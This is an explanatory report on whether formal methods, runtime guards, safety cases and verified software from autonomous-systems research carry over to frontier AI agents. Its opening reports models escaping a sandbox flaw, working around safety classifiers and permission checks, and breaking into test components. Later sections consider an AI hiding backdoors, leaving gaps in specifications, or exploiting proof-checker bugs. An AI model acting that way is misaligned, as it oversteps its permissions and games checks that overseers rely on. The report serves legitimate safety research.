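A sandbox is also ordinary software, and the agent inside may find its bugs, whereas a neural network that steers an aircraft cannot look for gaps in its shield. During external testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it, which Anthropic rates as a low-severity incident. Anthropic also saw rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a task. OpenAI gave Astra 22 software components like those in OpenAI's internal systems, and Astra broke into ten. OpenAI says that further layers of protection surround such components, so breaking into one would not be enough to escape.

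University researchers have built guards with more expressive rules. AgentSpec, which Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun of Singapore Management University published in 2025, is a small language for writing them. In plain words, a rule could read:

```
WHEN   the agent is about to run a command
IF     the command deletes files outside the project folder
THEN   stop and ask the user
```

In tests with hand-written rules, AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe actions by coding agents and all hazardous actions by simulated household robots, and it made self-driving cars obey every traffic law tested. Checking the rules took only milliseconds. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught 87% of the risky code but kept the cars within the law in only five of eight scenarios. Poskitt and Sun had previously worked on making self-driving cars obey traffic laws, so this is a documented case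 of research moving from autonomous vehicles to language models, but again outside the American and British programmes.

AgentSpec checks only the next action, while a shield also accounts for what may follow. Pro2Guard, from the same group as AgentSpec, adds this look-ahead by estimating from past runs how often each situation leads to an unsafe one. For example, if agents that open a customer file go on to email it to an outsider in 4% of runs, a guard with a 3% threshold would step in when the agent opens the file. With low thresholds, Pro2Guard intervened early in up to 93.6% of unsafe household tasks. Its estimates depend on how well the past runs represent current behaviour, and a new model may behave differently.

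ShieldAgent, by Zhaorun Chen, Mintong Kang and Bo Li, uses a language model to turn written policies into rules that software can check. For each action, the guard looks up the relevant rules and estimates whether the action complies. The researchers tested it on about 3,000 pairs of instructions and action records from six web environments, many produced by attacks. It caught 90.1% of the violations.

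Such guards can apply exact logic and still give unreliable results. Software can usually determine whether a command deletes files outside a folder. But checking whether an email contains confidential information often requires a language model, and the guard then inherits that model's mistakes. Anthropic's "hard deny" rules have the same limit. Auto mode is never supposed to approve sending secrets outside, but a classifier must first recognise the secrets.

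Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich avoided this problem for one type of attack. Their system, CaMeL, turns the user's request into a short program before the agent reads any emails or websites. Text that arrives later can supply data to the program but cannot change its steps, and labels on the data control where it may go. In a standard test, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with a security guarantee, while an unprotected system completed 84%. The guarantee doesn't cover false information, so a misleading email can still produce a misleading summary. CaMeL's ideas come from software security, with no obvious influence from robot shields. It provides a guarantee around a language model at level 2, and a frontier developer took part in the research.

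### The UK institute's alignment grants

The UK's AI Security Institute pays for more theoretical work through its Alignment Project, which began in July 2025 with £15 million and offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The research areas included computational complexity, learning theory and guarantees in reinforcement learning, the last of which is the closest to constrained learning.

Under the institute's own alignment agenda, researchers want to prove theorems about training methods, such as that AI systems trained to debate each other would give honest answers if training worked perfectly. Neural network verifiers such as α,β-CROWN instead prove properties of a finished network's outputs. A theorem about a training method would apply to a model of any size, but real training never works perfectly, so developers would still need evidence of how close a particular model's training had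 come to that ideal.

The project's backers include the frontier developer Anthropic and UKRI, which funded the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme. Researchers in both autonomous systems and AI safety can apply to the project for funding, but the shared funder is not evidence that the project uses the earlier programme's results.

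## What has helped or hindered the move to frontier AI?

Runtime monitoring is the only one of the six methods in the previous section that has clearly played a part in release decisions, and there is no evidence that developers took it from research on autonomous systems. Researchers offer several explanations for the slow uptake: the rules are hard to write down, the uses are open-ended, the timing was unlucky, and the communities involved rarely meet. The programmes also had other goals, which may explain the slow uptake better than any of these.

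### Rules that a computer can check

A general assistant has no agreed equivalent of the exact centreline rule used for the taxiing aircraft. In September 2021, researchers from across the UK programme held a workshop on specification, from which Abeywickrama and colleagues drew ten open challenges. They deliberately postponed the question of how to write the specifications formally until researchers better understood what to require.

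One of the ten challenges is that specifications leave things out. Suppose a warehouse robot must never hit a wall. Software that builds a controller from this rule allows for anything the rule doesn't exclude, including walls that move and hit the robot, so it reports that no controller can obey the rule. Once engineers add that walls stay still, which a human worker would know without being told, the software finds a controller.

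Leahy and colleagues, a working group of the engineering association IEEE, write that people expect a human decision-maker to do something "reasonable" when circumstances change, but engineers find it very hard to turn that expectation into requirements.

Some of an assistant's duties are narrow enough to write down, however. Take an agent that handles a company's email and must never send a company file to an outsider. In the notation of the centreline rule, this becomes

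□ (send(f, r) → r ∈ S)

which means that whenever the agent sends a company file f to a recipient r, that recipient is on the list S of staff addresses. A program between the agent and the mail server can enforce this rule for a model of any size, because it only has to compare addresses.

But the agent could obey the rule and still paste the file's text into an email to a competitor. To prevent this, engineers need a rule about information instead of files. Computer security has one, called noninterference: if someone changes the contents of the company's files, everything the agent sends outside must stay the same. For any two versions a and b of the files,

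output(a) = output(b)

This stops the leak, but the agent can no longer tell a customer when an order will arrive, because that depends on company records. The company has to add exceptions. An exception for delivery dates is easy to write, but one for "whatever the customer needs to know" again depends on what is reasonable.

Both rules also depend on an assumption like the one about walls. If an address on the staff list forwards mail to a contractor, the file leaves the company even though the agent obeyed the rule.

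The example shows that developers could specify and enforce useful parts of an assistant's behaviour, much as CaMeL does. The lack of a specification is therefore a good explanation for why nobody has proved a frontier model harmless, but a weaker one for why narrower guarantees are missing.

The record of the six methods supports the same conclusion. Monitors, which have moved furthest into frontier AI, can learn from examples of harmful text, so developers don't need a formula for harm. But Safe RLHF and out-of-distribution detection can also work without a formula, and developers don't report using either, so something else must have held these methods back. Proofs also face the computational limits described earlier, even when the rule is exact.

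### Conditions for an assistant that does everything

Many of the programmes' methods, such as a monitor that stops a shuttle in fog, start by defining the conditions a system is designed to operate in, known as its operational design domain. Responsible AI UK and the European Trustworthy AI Association credit this approach with significant progress in assessing older kinds of machine learning. They find general-purpose models far harder to assess because people may use them for almost anything.

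The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, also see a cultural cause. According to their report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), machine learning researchers tend to look for solutions that work in many environments. They often define the conditions of use only implicitly, as whatever the training or test data cover. Nobody can say exactly which conditions the data cover when a model is trained on a large part of the internet.

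One response is to set limits for each use. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) proposed operational design domains for general models. Khlaaf argued that evaluating these models had become intractable because they had so many possible applications, each with its own risks. Under the proposal, an auditor would choose one application, describe its conditions and look for hazards within them.

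For example, a company could use a general model only to pay invoices:

| Condition | Limit | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | One of 200 approved account numbers | Compare the number with a list |
| Amount | At most £5,000 per payment | Compare two numbers |
| Frequency | At most 20 payments a day | Count them |
| Tools | Reading invoices and making payments | Provide no other tools |
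| Invoice text | No hidden instructions to the agent | Use a classifier, which can make mistakes |

The first four limits hold even if the agent follows a hidden instruction. The company can lose at most 20 × £5,000 = £100,000 a day, and the money can only go to approved suppliers. Like a drone's top speed, these limits let engineers calculate a worst case.

This reply is convincing for the company that uses the agent, but it helps the model's developer much less. The developer sells the same model to other customers, some of whom will set no limits, and must consider them too when deciding whether to release it. Responsible Ai UK and its partner suggest that systems with a focused purpose may be more useful and accurate than models meant for everyone. A focused system would suit the older methods better, but it would not be the general kind of model that frontier developers build.

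### The programmes' dates

The UK programme settled most of its agenda two years before ChatGPT. Its governance and security nodes ran from 1 November 2020 to April 2024, according to Horizon's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* and Istanbul Technical University's *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Security*.

| Date | Public programmes | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | | Google researchers publish the transformer |
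| August 2017 | DARPA calls for Assured Autonomy proposals | |
| June 2020 | Southampton announces the UK hub | OpenAI opens GPT-3 to outside developers |
| November 2020 | Six UK nodes begin | |
| November 2022 | | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| April 2024 | Governance and security nodes end | |

The security node was 25 months into its 42-month term when ChatGPT appeared. The node had already hired its researchers and chosen its projects with drones and vehicles in mind. Jeremy Silver, who led the innovation centre Digital Catapult, told a UK Parliament committee that the launch had surprised everybody and "shifted the agenda".

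Large language models were less of a surprise to researchers. The Alan Turing Institute's *Response to large language models inquiry* (2023) notes that researchers had studied them for years before ChatGPT. The programme could also add research after it began. In February 2021, UKRI opened a £3 million call for research on responsibility (UKRI, 2021). The fund behind the programme allowed such changes too. Technopolis' *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF) Final Evaluation* (2026) reports that the programmes it studied in detail adapted to COVID-19 and to users' changing needs.

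Timing probably hindered the move to frontier AI, but it does not explain choices that programmes made well after ChatGPT's release. Only two of the first 11 projects in NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which had its first deadline in 2023, were mainly about generative AI. Applicants had only months to react to ChatGPT, and researchers usually propose work they already know how to do. But DARPA announced SABER more than two years after ChatGPT and still excluded generative foundation models.

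Differences in pace may matter more than the starting dates. Responsible Ai UK and its partner estimate that AI advances in sprints of 6 to 12 months, while new regulations or technical standards take three to five years. AI would then go through three to ten sprints while a standard was being developed. Slow uptake is normal by historical comparison. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report, points out that safety norms for new technologies have often taken decades to mature.

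### Two communities with different habits

The National Academies' committee found "minimal interaction" between machine learning researchers and safety engineers. It considered its most important finding to be that the two groups have different methods, standards and cultures. For example, they expect different levels of accuracy. The best image classifier the committee cites labels 97% of pictures correctly in a standard test, which is an excellent score, but a safety engineer may need a system that fails once in a billion times. The classifier's error rate is 30 million times as high, so the engineer has to add other sensors and safeguards around it.

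This finding is a committee's considered judgement, not a measurement. The National Academies also limited the study to physical systems such as vehicles and medical robots, and did not focus on chatbots, so the finding is only indirect evidence about the companies that build frontier models.

Studies of the literature provide numbers, but they measure slightly different things. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research in November 2023 and followed references from 11 influential papers. They screened 2,783 papers and kept 383. Then they mapped which terms appeared together in titles and abstracts, and found four clusters:

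- human and social concerns, including trust and assurance
- safe reinforcement learning, with its constraints and stability proofs
- the reliability of classifiers
- adversarial attacks and defences

About 10% of the papers presented algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without testing them. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering.

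The review's map suggests that the two communities work on related problems, so a lack of shared topics is unlikely to be the obstacle. The map doesn't show whether the researchers read each other's work. The review also leaves out online forums and most preprints, where much research on frontier models first appears, and its coverage ends before most of the recent work on agents.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined co-authorship in 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics, selected from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. In this sample, 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same camp. If authors from two camps of similar size chose partners at random, the figure would be about half. Just 5% of the papers provided more than 85% of the connections between the camps, so contact depended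 on very few people.

However, this study compares safety and ethics researchers, and none of the 12 conferences specialises in robotics or verification. The method may also exaggerate the divide, because Roytburg and Miller classify authors by the keywords in their papers, which automatically makes two people who write a paper together look more alike. The study shows that neighbouring groups in AI research can remain separate for years, but nobody seems to have measured how separate frontier safety researchers are from the people who verify drones.

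### The same words, used differently

The closest thing to a direct comparison is *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a York paper on how work on frontier AI uses safety cases. It finds that this work borrowed the method's name and notation but left out much of the practice. Safety engineers build the argument from the start of development until the system is retired, whereas in the frontier literature it mostly addresses whether a finished model is safe to deploy.

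Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because test planes didn't crash. For a language model, those decisions could include changing the training to limit what it learns about biological weapons. They also found that an influential proposal to review "risk cases" alongside safety cases included little of the idea's history. Risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and Britain's defence ministry had rejected them.

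These examples are good evidence that knowledge was lost in the move to frontier AI. However, Habli helped write York's guidance, so he has an interest in the older practice. Some of the differences may also be sensible adaptations. Anthropic's August 2026 argument also included an analysis of how the company trained its models, which is closer to what Feakins and colleagues recommend.

The word "safety" causes confusion. Khlaaf complains that AI researchers often use it to mean alignment, so a system counts as safe if it does what people intend. For safety engineers, such a system can still cause harm. For example, a self-driving car may have to move into the correct lane before a turn, and a separate safety rule may forbid it from making another driver brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that cuts in sharply to reach the lane meets the requirement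 but breaks the safety rule.

This criticism was fairer in 2023 than it is now, because frontier developers' safety frameworks focus mainly on misuse, which is exactly this kind of harm.

### People who crossed over

Several of the results that reached research on language models came with people who moved into that field, including Nicholas Carlini, David Bau and some of the AgentSpec and Safe RLHF researchers. These cases suggest that moving researchers helps, but they may overstate how much, because a career is easier to trace than a paper's influence.

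Government work on frontier AI has created a few more contacts. The UK government lists John McDermid, a safety engineer at York, among the senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report, alongside Ramchurn. The Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience* describes a project, connected to the AI Security Institute's strategy, on AI that supports difficult decisions. These roles bring people together, but they aren't evidence that any particular method moved to frontier AI with them.

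Pay, computing power and access to models are also plausible obstacles, but there is little direct evidence about them. Access clearly matters for methods that look inside a model. Researchers who wanted to verify language models worked with GPT-2 and other open models because they could inspect the weights. But AgentSpec, which works from outside the model and could run around a commercial agent, also remains at level 2.

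The UK nodes' budgets were small by the standards of frontier AI. The governance node had £3.2 million for almost three and a half years, or roughly £150,000 a year for each of its six universities if split equally. That pays for a few researchers but not for training a large model. Research on regulation has little need to train one, so the lack of computing power would have mattered more for the technical nodes.

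### What the programmes' own people say

After a workshop in April 2025, Responsible Ai UK and its European partner wrote that moving approaches from projects such as TAS and Confiance.ai into mainstream, large-scale practice "remains a significant challenge". The admission is more credible because it comes from people who ran the programmes and had every reason to present their work as a success.

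Several obstacles have been reported. Audits are expensive and need expertise that smaller companies lack. General toolkits often don't meet the certification requirements of fields such as healthcare. Evaluating a system takes a lot of manual work, and many AI professionals regard governance as an unwelcome burden.

Most of these problems concern hospitals, regulated businesses and small firms. Frontier developers can afford audits, so cost is a less convincing explanation in their case. The two organisations also call for a better understanding of why companies don't adopt the toolkits, which suggests that their list rests more on experience than on systematic research.

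### Was frontier AI ever the goal?

One objection to this inquiry is that the programmes were not meant to influence frontier AI. DARPA wanted reliable military vehicles. Michael Boniface, the UK programme's impact director, listed its successes in the TAS Hub brochure as healthcare, regulation, public engagement and creative opportunities for people with disabilities. Technopolis judged the fund by its flexibility, its support for interdisciplinary research and its usefulness to government departments. A programme could succeed by these standards even if no frontier developer had heard of it.

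People working on frontier AI also separated general-purpose models from specialised systems. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, written for its 2023 summit, covered only general-purpose models. It excluded powerful specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and would also have excluded a neural network for taxiing aircraft.

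The objection is right about how to judge the programmes' success. But the UK programme's scope was broader than its projects. When the nodes started, UKRI defined autonomous systems as anything from software algorithms to robots that could make independent decisions, which would include many of today's AI agents. A government deciding whether to fund similar research to make frontier AI safer also needs to know how the earlier programmes turned out. It may have to wait until April 2027 for a full answer on the nodes that finished in April 2024, because Technopolis expects the fund's results to take two to three years to appear after a programme ends.

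The explanations can be ranked by how good the evidence for them is:

1. **Different goals.** Funders and researchers put their aims and exclusions in writing, so this explanation needs the least guesswork.
2. **Missing specifications.** Several groups of experts describe the problem independently, and the file example shows where a precise rule breaks down. Methods that can do without a formula have still had mixed success.
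3. **Open-ended uses.** Experts largely agree on this too, but a bounded task solves much of the problem for companies that use agents.
4. **Separate communities.** The careers of Carlini and Bau fit this explanation, as do the York researchers' findings on safety cases. The large studies, however, compare other groups.
5. **Timing.** The dates are certain, but SABER and most of NSF's first projects kept to older kinds of system after ChatGPT.
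6. **Pay, computing power and access.** These may matter more than their place in the ranking suggests. A survey of where the programmes' researchers went to work, and why, would be a good way to find out.

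## Can AI-written proofs make formal assurance practical?

AI-written proofs are making it practical to verify important software, and may soon do the same for controllers with a narrow job, such as balancing an electricity grid. They help much less with frontier models themselves, because nobody has a mathematical model of everything a frontier model can affect or an exact definition of the harm it must avoid.

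### Six weeks to hijack a drone

From 2012 to 2017 DARPA ran a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) to build vehicles that hackers could not take over remotely. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how DARPA tested them. A "Red Team" of professional hackers had six weeks with the vehicles, their source code and their design documents. Only remote attacks counted, and the programme assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

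At the start, the Red Team found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They connected to a small commercial quadcopter in mid-flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the drone themselves.

Researchers then rebuilt most of the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 lines, and proved that it never reads or writes memory it shouldn't, which rules out many common attacks. They also proved that the software ignores any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials, and that every valid message that reaches the drone eventually gets a response from the motors. An attacker can still jam the radio so that no message arrives. The Red Team tried to break in for another six weeks but failed.

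The next test was harder because it included unverified software, as real vehicles do. Engineers added a camera application, running on ordinary Linux, to the same computer as the verified code. Only seL4 kept the two apart. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which memory and devices each program may use. The Red Team received administrator rights on the Linux side, but in six weeks it could neither break out nor disturb the flight. In one test, it attacked while the drone was in the air and destroyed the camera application, but the drone kept flying normally.

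Boeing used the same design in its Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two pilots. The safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

The failed attacks and the proofs don't show how well the camera software works. If the taxiing drone's neural network ran on the Linux side, seL4 would stop a hacker from using it to take over the flight controls. But a shadow could still cause the network to produce a wrong estimate, and a controller that relied on that estimate would steer the drone off the runway.

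### Forty-eight lines of proof for each line of code

seL4 is about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof takes 480,000. The table compares it with other verified software, using figures that Fisher and colleagues collected.

| Software | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof per line of code | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 microkernel | 10,000 | 480,000 | 48 | 13 |
| CertiKOS, which runs several operating systems on one machine | 2,000 | 18,500 | 9 | 1 |
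| SHA-256/HMAC, for checking that data are unaltered | 407 | 14,400 | 35 | Not given |
| RockSalt, a checker for untrusted browser code | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | Under 2 |

Of the 13 person-years spent on seL4, two went to designing and writing it and 11 to the proof. Its developers spent another nine improving their tools. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), gives a later estimate of 27 person-years for 9,300 lines, or about 340 lines per person per year. At that rate, a million-line program would take around 2,900 person-years, and in practice the effort has tended to grow faster than the program.

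Some of the effort goes into working out what to prove. CompCert, a verified compiler, took only three person-years, although its code and proof together came to 42,000 lines. A compiler translates programs into machine code, so the definition of "correct" is short. The machine code must do what the original program does. CompCert also works in more than ten passes, and its author could prove each one separately. A microkernel has no such short definition of correctness, and its parts depend heavily on one another.

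Skilled people were scarce too. A 2006 study estimated that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods. Fisher and colleagues advised engineers to verify only the parts that everything else depends on, and to write those parts and their proofs together. Proving existing code is harder because someone first has to work out what its programmers intended.

CompCert is also a good test of what formal verification achieves. John Regehr's team tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and reported 325 bugs, some of them in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in a part that nobody had yet verified and in the compiler's description of the hardware. The team spent six years of computing time testing CompCert and found none of the wrong-code errors it had found in every other compiler.

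### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Proofs about a vehicle's software don't cover what the vehicle does to its surroundings. In May 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a way to include them, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their proposal has three parts:

- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world
- a **specification**, which states which effects are acceptable
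- a **verifier**, which checks a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right

The proposal is linked to earlier research on autonomous systems through two of its co-authors. Sanjit Seshia's Berkeley group built VerifAI with funding from Assured Autonomy, and Clark Barrett helped create Reluplex.

For example, an AI system might control batteries on an electricity grid that should run at 50 hertz. If a power station fails, the frequency drops, and the batteries must release power quickly to restore it. In this example, the danger limit is 49.5 hertz, and the specification allows at most a 1 in 5,000 chance of reaching it after a failure.

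In a deliberately simple world model, a failure lowers the grid frequency to 49.9 hertz. Each second, with the AI in control, the frequency then rises by 0.1 hertz with probability 0.9 or falls by 0.1 hertz with probability 0.1. The episode ends when the frequency returns to 50 hertz or reaches the limit.

A proof can use a certificate, here a function V that assigns a number to each frequency:

| Frequency | V |
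|---|---|
| 50.0 Hz | 1/59,049 |
| 49.9 Hz | 1/6,561 |
| 49.8 Hz | 1/729 |
| 49.7 Hz | 1/81 |
| 49.6 Hz | 1/9 |
| 49.5 Hz | 1 |

Each step down multiplies V by 9. At any frequency between the two ends, the average value of V one second later is therefore

0.9 × V/9 + 0.1 × 9V = 0.1V + 0.9V = V

so the average never rises above its starting value of 1/6,561. V is 1 at the limit and never negative, which means that the probability of reaching the limit can't exceed this average. The chance of trouble is at most 1 in 6,561, and the controller meets the specification.

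Anyone can check this certificate with one line of arithmetic, but finding the right function takes insight. On a real grid, the certificate would have to cover thousands of continuous quantities and a controller that may be a neural network. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann suggests training a second network to serve as the certificate. AI would search for the certificate, and a small trusted program would check the result.

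The "gatekeeper" uses the same division of labour. An AI system proposes a grid controller along with a proof, and the gatekeeper lets the controller act only if the proof passes. While the controller runs, a monitor compares the grid with the world model and hands over to a backup controller if the two don't match. The grid operator uses only the checked controller and never deals with the powerful AI directly. Even a model with harmful goals could then do no more than the proof permits, at least through this route.

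But a gatekeeper would accept the certificate in the table even if its world model were wrong. If several power stations failed together in a storm, and the frequency fell with probability 0.2 each second instead of 0.1, the true chance of reaching the limit would be about 1 in 341, more than 19 times the proven bound.

### How Safeguarded AI changed course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, set out to build this with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. Work began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027.

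The original plan had three strands. The first was a common mathematical language for world models, specifications and proofs, with software to handle them. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 projects on the theory alone, including one led by Radu Calinescu, who had led the resilience node of the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme. The second strand was a single £18 million award to develop the AI that would write models and proofs. In the third, teams would use the gatekeeper in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. Nine teams started on this in April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

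ARIA cancelled the £18 million award shortly before choosing a winner and put the money into the tools instead. Proposals had been due on 1 October 2025. In an ARIA interview that November, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than expected. Dalrymple said that general models would soon be able to do much of the work without a specialised team, and that the competition would most likely have ended without a winner.

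Progress since then has supported this judgement about ability. But ARIA had also wanted the award to go to a non-profit with exemplary governance and security, and the programme now relies on general models from companies whose governance it can't set.

Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, published a new thesis in May 2026. The original aim was to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. Ammann wrote that timely international consensus on this had "become less likely", so the programme would help society withstand powerful AI instead. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's current page, describes rapid progress as "falsifying the hypothesis" that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper works only if people can't get the same model without one, and a proof can't make developers use a gatekeeper.

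ARIA therefore dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems and moved to cybersecurity. Dalrymple cited the HACMS programme as evidence that verified software can resist attack. Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, was then about to become ARIA's chief executive.

In the new call, ARIA offered £20 million and expected to fund three to six teams to build verified software, plus a Red Team to attack it. It has since backed eight projects with £22 million. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA planned to notify applicants to a further round by 30 November, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

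Projects in the first round were due to start on 1 September 2026 and work in eight-week cycles:

1. For six weeks, a team builds a component and proves that it meets a stated specification.
2. For one week, the Red Team tries to break it.
3. In the last week, the team studies the Red Team's report and chooses a new target.

One week is short compared with the six weeks in HACMS, but the Red Team can follow the work from the beginning and use AI to search for weaknesses. On this timetable, the first cycle would have ended in late October. ARIA's announcement of the projects contains no results yet.

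### What AI can prove now

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main library, certified it the next day after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A 76,000-line version followed within days, and Michael Rubinstein confirmed that too (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

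The first version was about 35 times as long as the seL4 proof, and the second less than a sixth as long. Lines in different proof languages aren't strictly comparable, but proof length is clearly no longer the obstacle it was when people wrote each line. No one had to trust Claude or read 17 million lines, because the checker accepts only valid steps.

The Riemann hypothesis, however, is easier to specify than a microkernel. Mathematicians agreed long ago on exactly what it states: every zero of the Riemann zeta function, apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has a real part of 1/2. To check that Claude proved the right statement, a reader needs to read only a few lines of definitions. A specification for an operating system or an electricity grid may be long, and its readers may disagree about whether it is the right one.

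Results for software are less spectacular. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 formal specifications. For each one, a language model had to write a program and a proof that a checker would accept. General-purpose models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny's tools fill in many proof steps automatically, which probably explains much of the gap. These were 2025 models, and today's would probably do considerably better. But the benchmark supplied every specification, while developers on a real project have to write their own.

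A more practical example is zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer. Ammann describes it in an open letter, SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. A team at the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib in that language. They proved that compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns the original:

decompress(compress(x)) = x

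This guarantee is useful for software that so many people rely on, but it is a weak specification on its own. A program that returned every file unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. The equation also covers only files that the program compressed itself, so it does not cover a damaged file that an attacker has designed to make the decompressor fail. Engineers can add properties that cover both problems, but only if they think of them.

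ARIA expects to pay about £2.5–3.5 million for each project on AI-written proofs, usually with two to four people, and allows up to £200,000 for computing in an average eight-week cycle. If a person-year costs £100,000, the 27 person-years spent on seL4 would have cost £2.7 million, about the same as one of these grants. If ARIA's teams verify far more than 9,300 lines of comparably difficult code for that money, the programme will have shown that proofs have become much cheaper.

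### Safe software from an untrusted author

ARIA argues in its call that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", because a small checker can verify a proof regardless of who wrote it. This is right about the proof but less clearly right about the rest of the work, since AI will also help write the specification and the world model, and no checker can verify that those match what people wanted.

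Suppose that an AI system drafts the grid's specification and mentions only the frequency. It could then design a controller that keeps the grid at 50 hertz by repeatedly cutting power to one town, and the proof that the controller meets the specification would still be valid. The system might have left the gap by mistake or on purpose, and the proof would look the same in both cases.

Ammann's thesis argues that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will have to trust specifications and assumptions, so part of the programme is about helping them examine both. One open question in the thesis is how far the approach still depends on AI being "aligned and reliable".

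A proof about a program also provides very little evidence about the AI that wrote it. If Claude proves the Riemann hypothesis, the proof is correct whatever Claude's goals are. The same model could write a flawless grid controller and also hide a backdoor in an unverified program. A developer who wants to show that a model won't sabotage its work would need a proof about the model's own behaviour, which is subject to the limits on neural network verification described earlier.

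Verified software could help frontier developers most directly by containing agents, since frontier models have already exploited flaws in sandboxes and similar software during tests. The second HACMS test was good preparation for this problem because it gave expert attackers full control of one part of a computer and challenged them to get out. A developer could put an agent in the attackers' place, behind a barrier whose code has been proved correct.

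Such a barrier would work only as long as its assumptions held. An agent might exploit a fault in the processor, or learn secrets from how long an operation takes. If it is allowed to send email, it could also email a harmful file without attacking any software. Cybersecurity in general has the same limit. ARIA estimates that only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks on software alone. The rest involves phishing, other deception of people or tampering with suppliers, which perfect code would not prevent.

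The proof checker needs scrutiny too, because an AI system under pressure to produce proofs might find a bug that makes the checker accept a false proof. ARIA includes checkers among the software its teams could verify.

### Proofs about symbols, and the world outside

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is among the most detailed criticisms of guaranteed safe AI. Dickson argues that a proof is about symbols and applies to the physical world only as far as the symbols describe it correctly. Engineers can describe a computer program almost perfectly, but many of the dangers people fear most from AI involve biology or human society, for which no comparable description exists. To prove that a new molecule can't hurt anyone, for example, they would need an accurate model of the human body and precise data about its current state, which Dickson doubts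 anyone could collect.

Dickson also expected that AI would not improve such models enough until it was too late to matter. The Riemann proof doesn't settle this point, because it didn't require modelling anything physical. AI has improved faster at proving things than at supplying true assumptions about the world.

The programme's main reply is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. In the grid example, engineers who don't know how often the frequency will fall could assume only that the probability is at most 0.2 each second. A certificate that grows by a factor of 4 per step, instead of 9, covers every probability up to that limit. At the limit itself, the average one second later is

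0.8 × V/4 + 0.2 × 4V = 0.2V + 0.8V = V

and at lower probabilities it is smaller. The new guarantee survives the storm. But V now starts at 1/4⁴, so the proved risk is 1 in 256, which fails the specification of 1 in 5,000. The operator would have to buy more batteries or accept a higher risk. A very cautious model of something as complicated as the human body might rule out every useful action.

Even that only helps with uncertainty that someone thought to include. For surprises, the programme relies on backup controllers and on monitors that compare the world with the model. This is reasonable for a power grid, where the operator can measure the frequency many times a second and knows safe ways to respond. It is much weaker for an AI system that gives medical or political advice, because the effects may appear years later and no backup can undo them.

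The programme can answer Dickson best in cybersecurity, because engineers can describe the behaviour of software precisely. ARIA argues that pure software has a limited attack surface that people could in principle describe completely. It concedes that a specification may still be incomplete and miss real attacks, so it funds a Red Team. But by moving to cybersecurity, ARIA has postponed the harder test of whether its methods work on physical systems. Ammann's thesis still lists energy grids as a later goal, and leaves open whether there will be another call for applications in 2027, the programme's last year.
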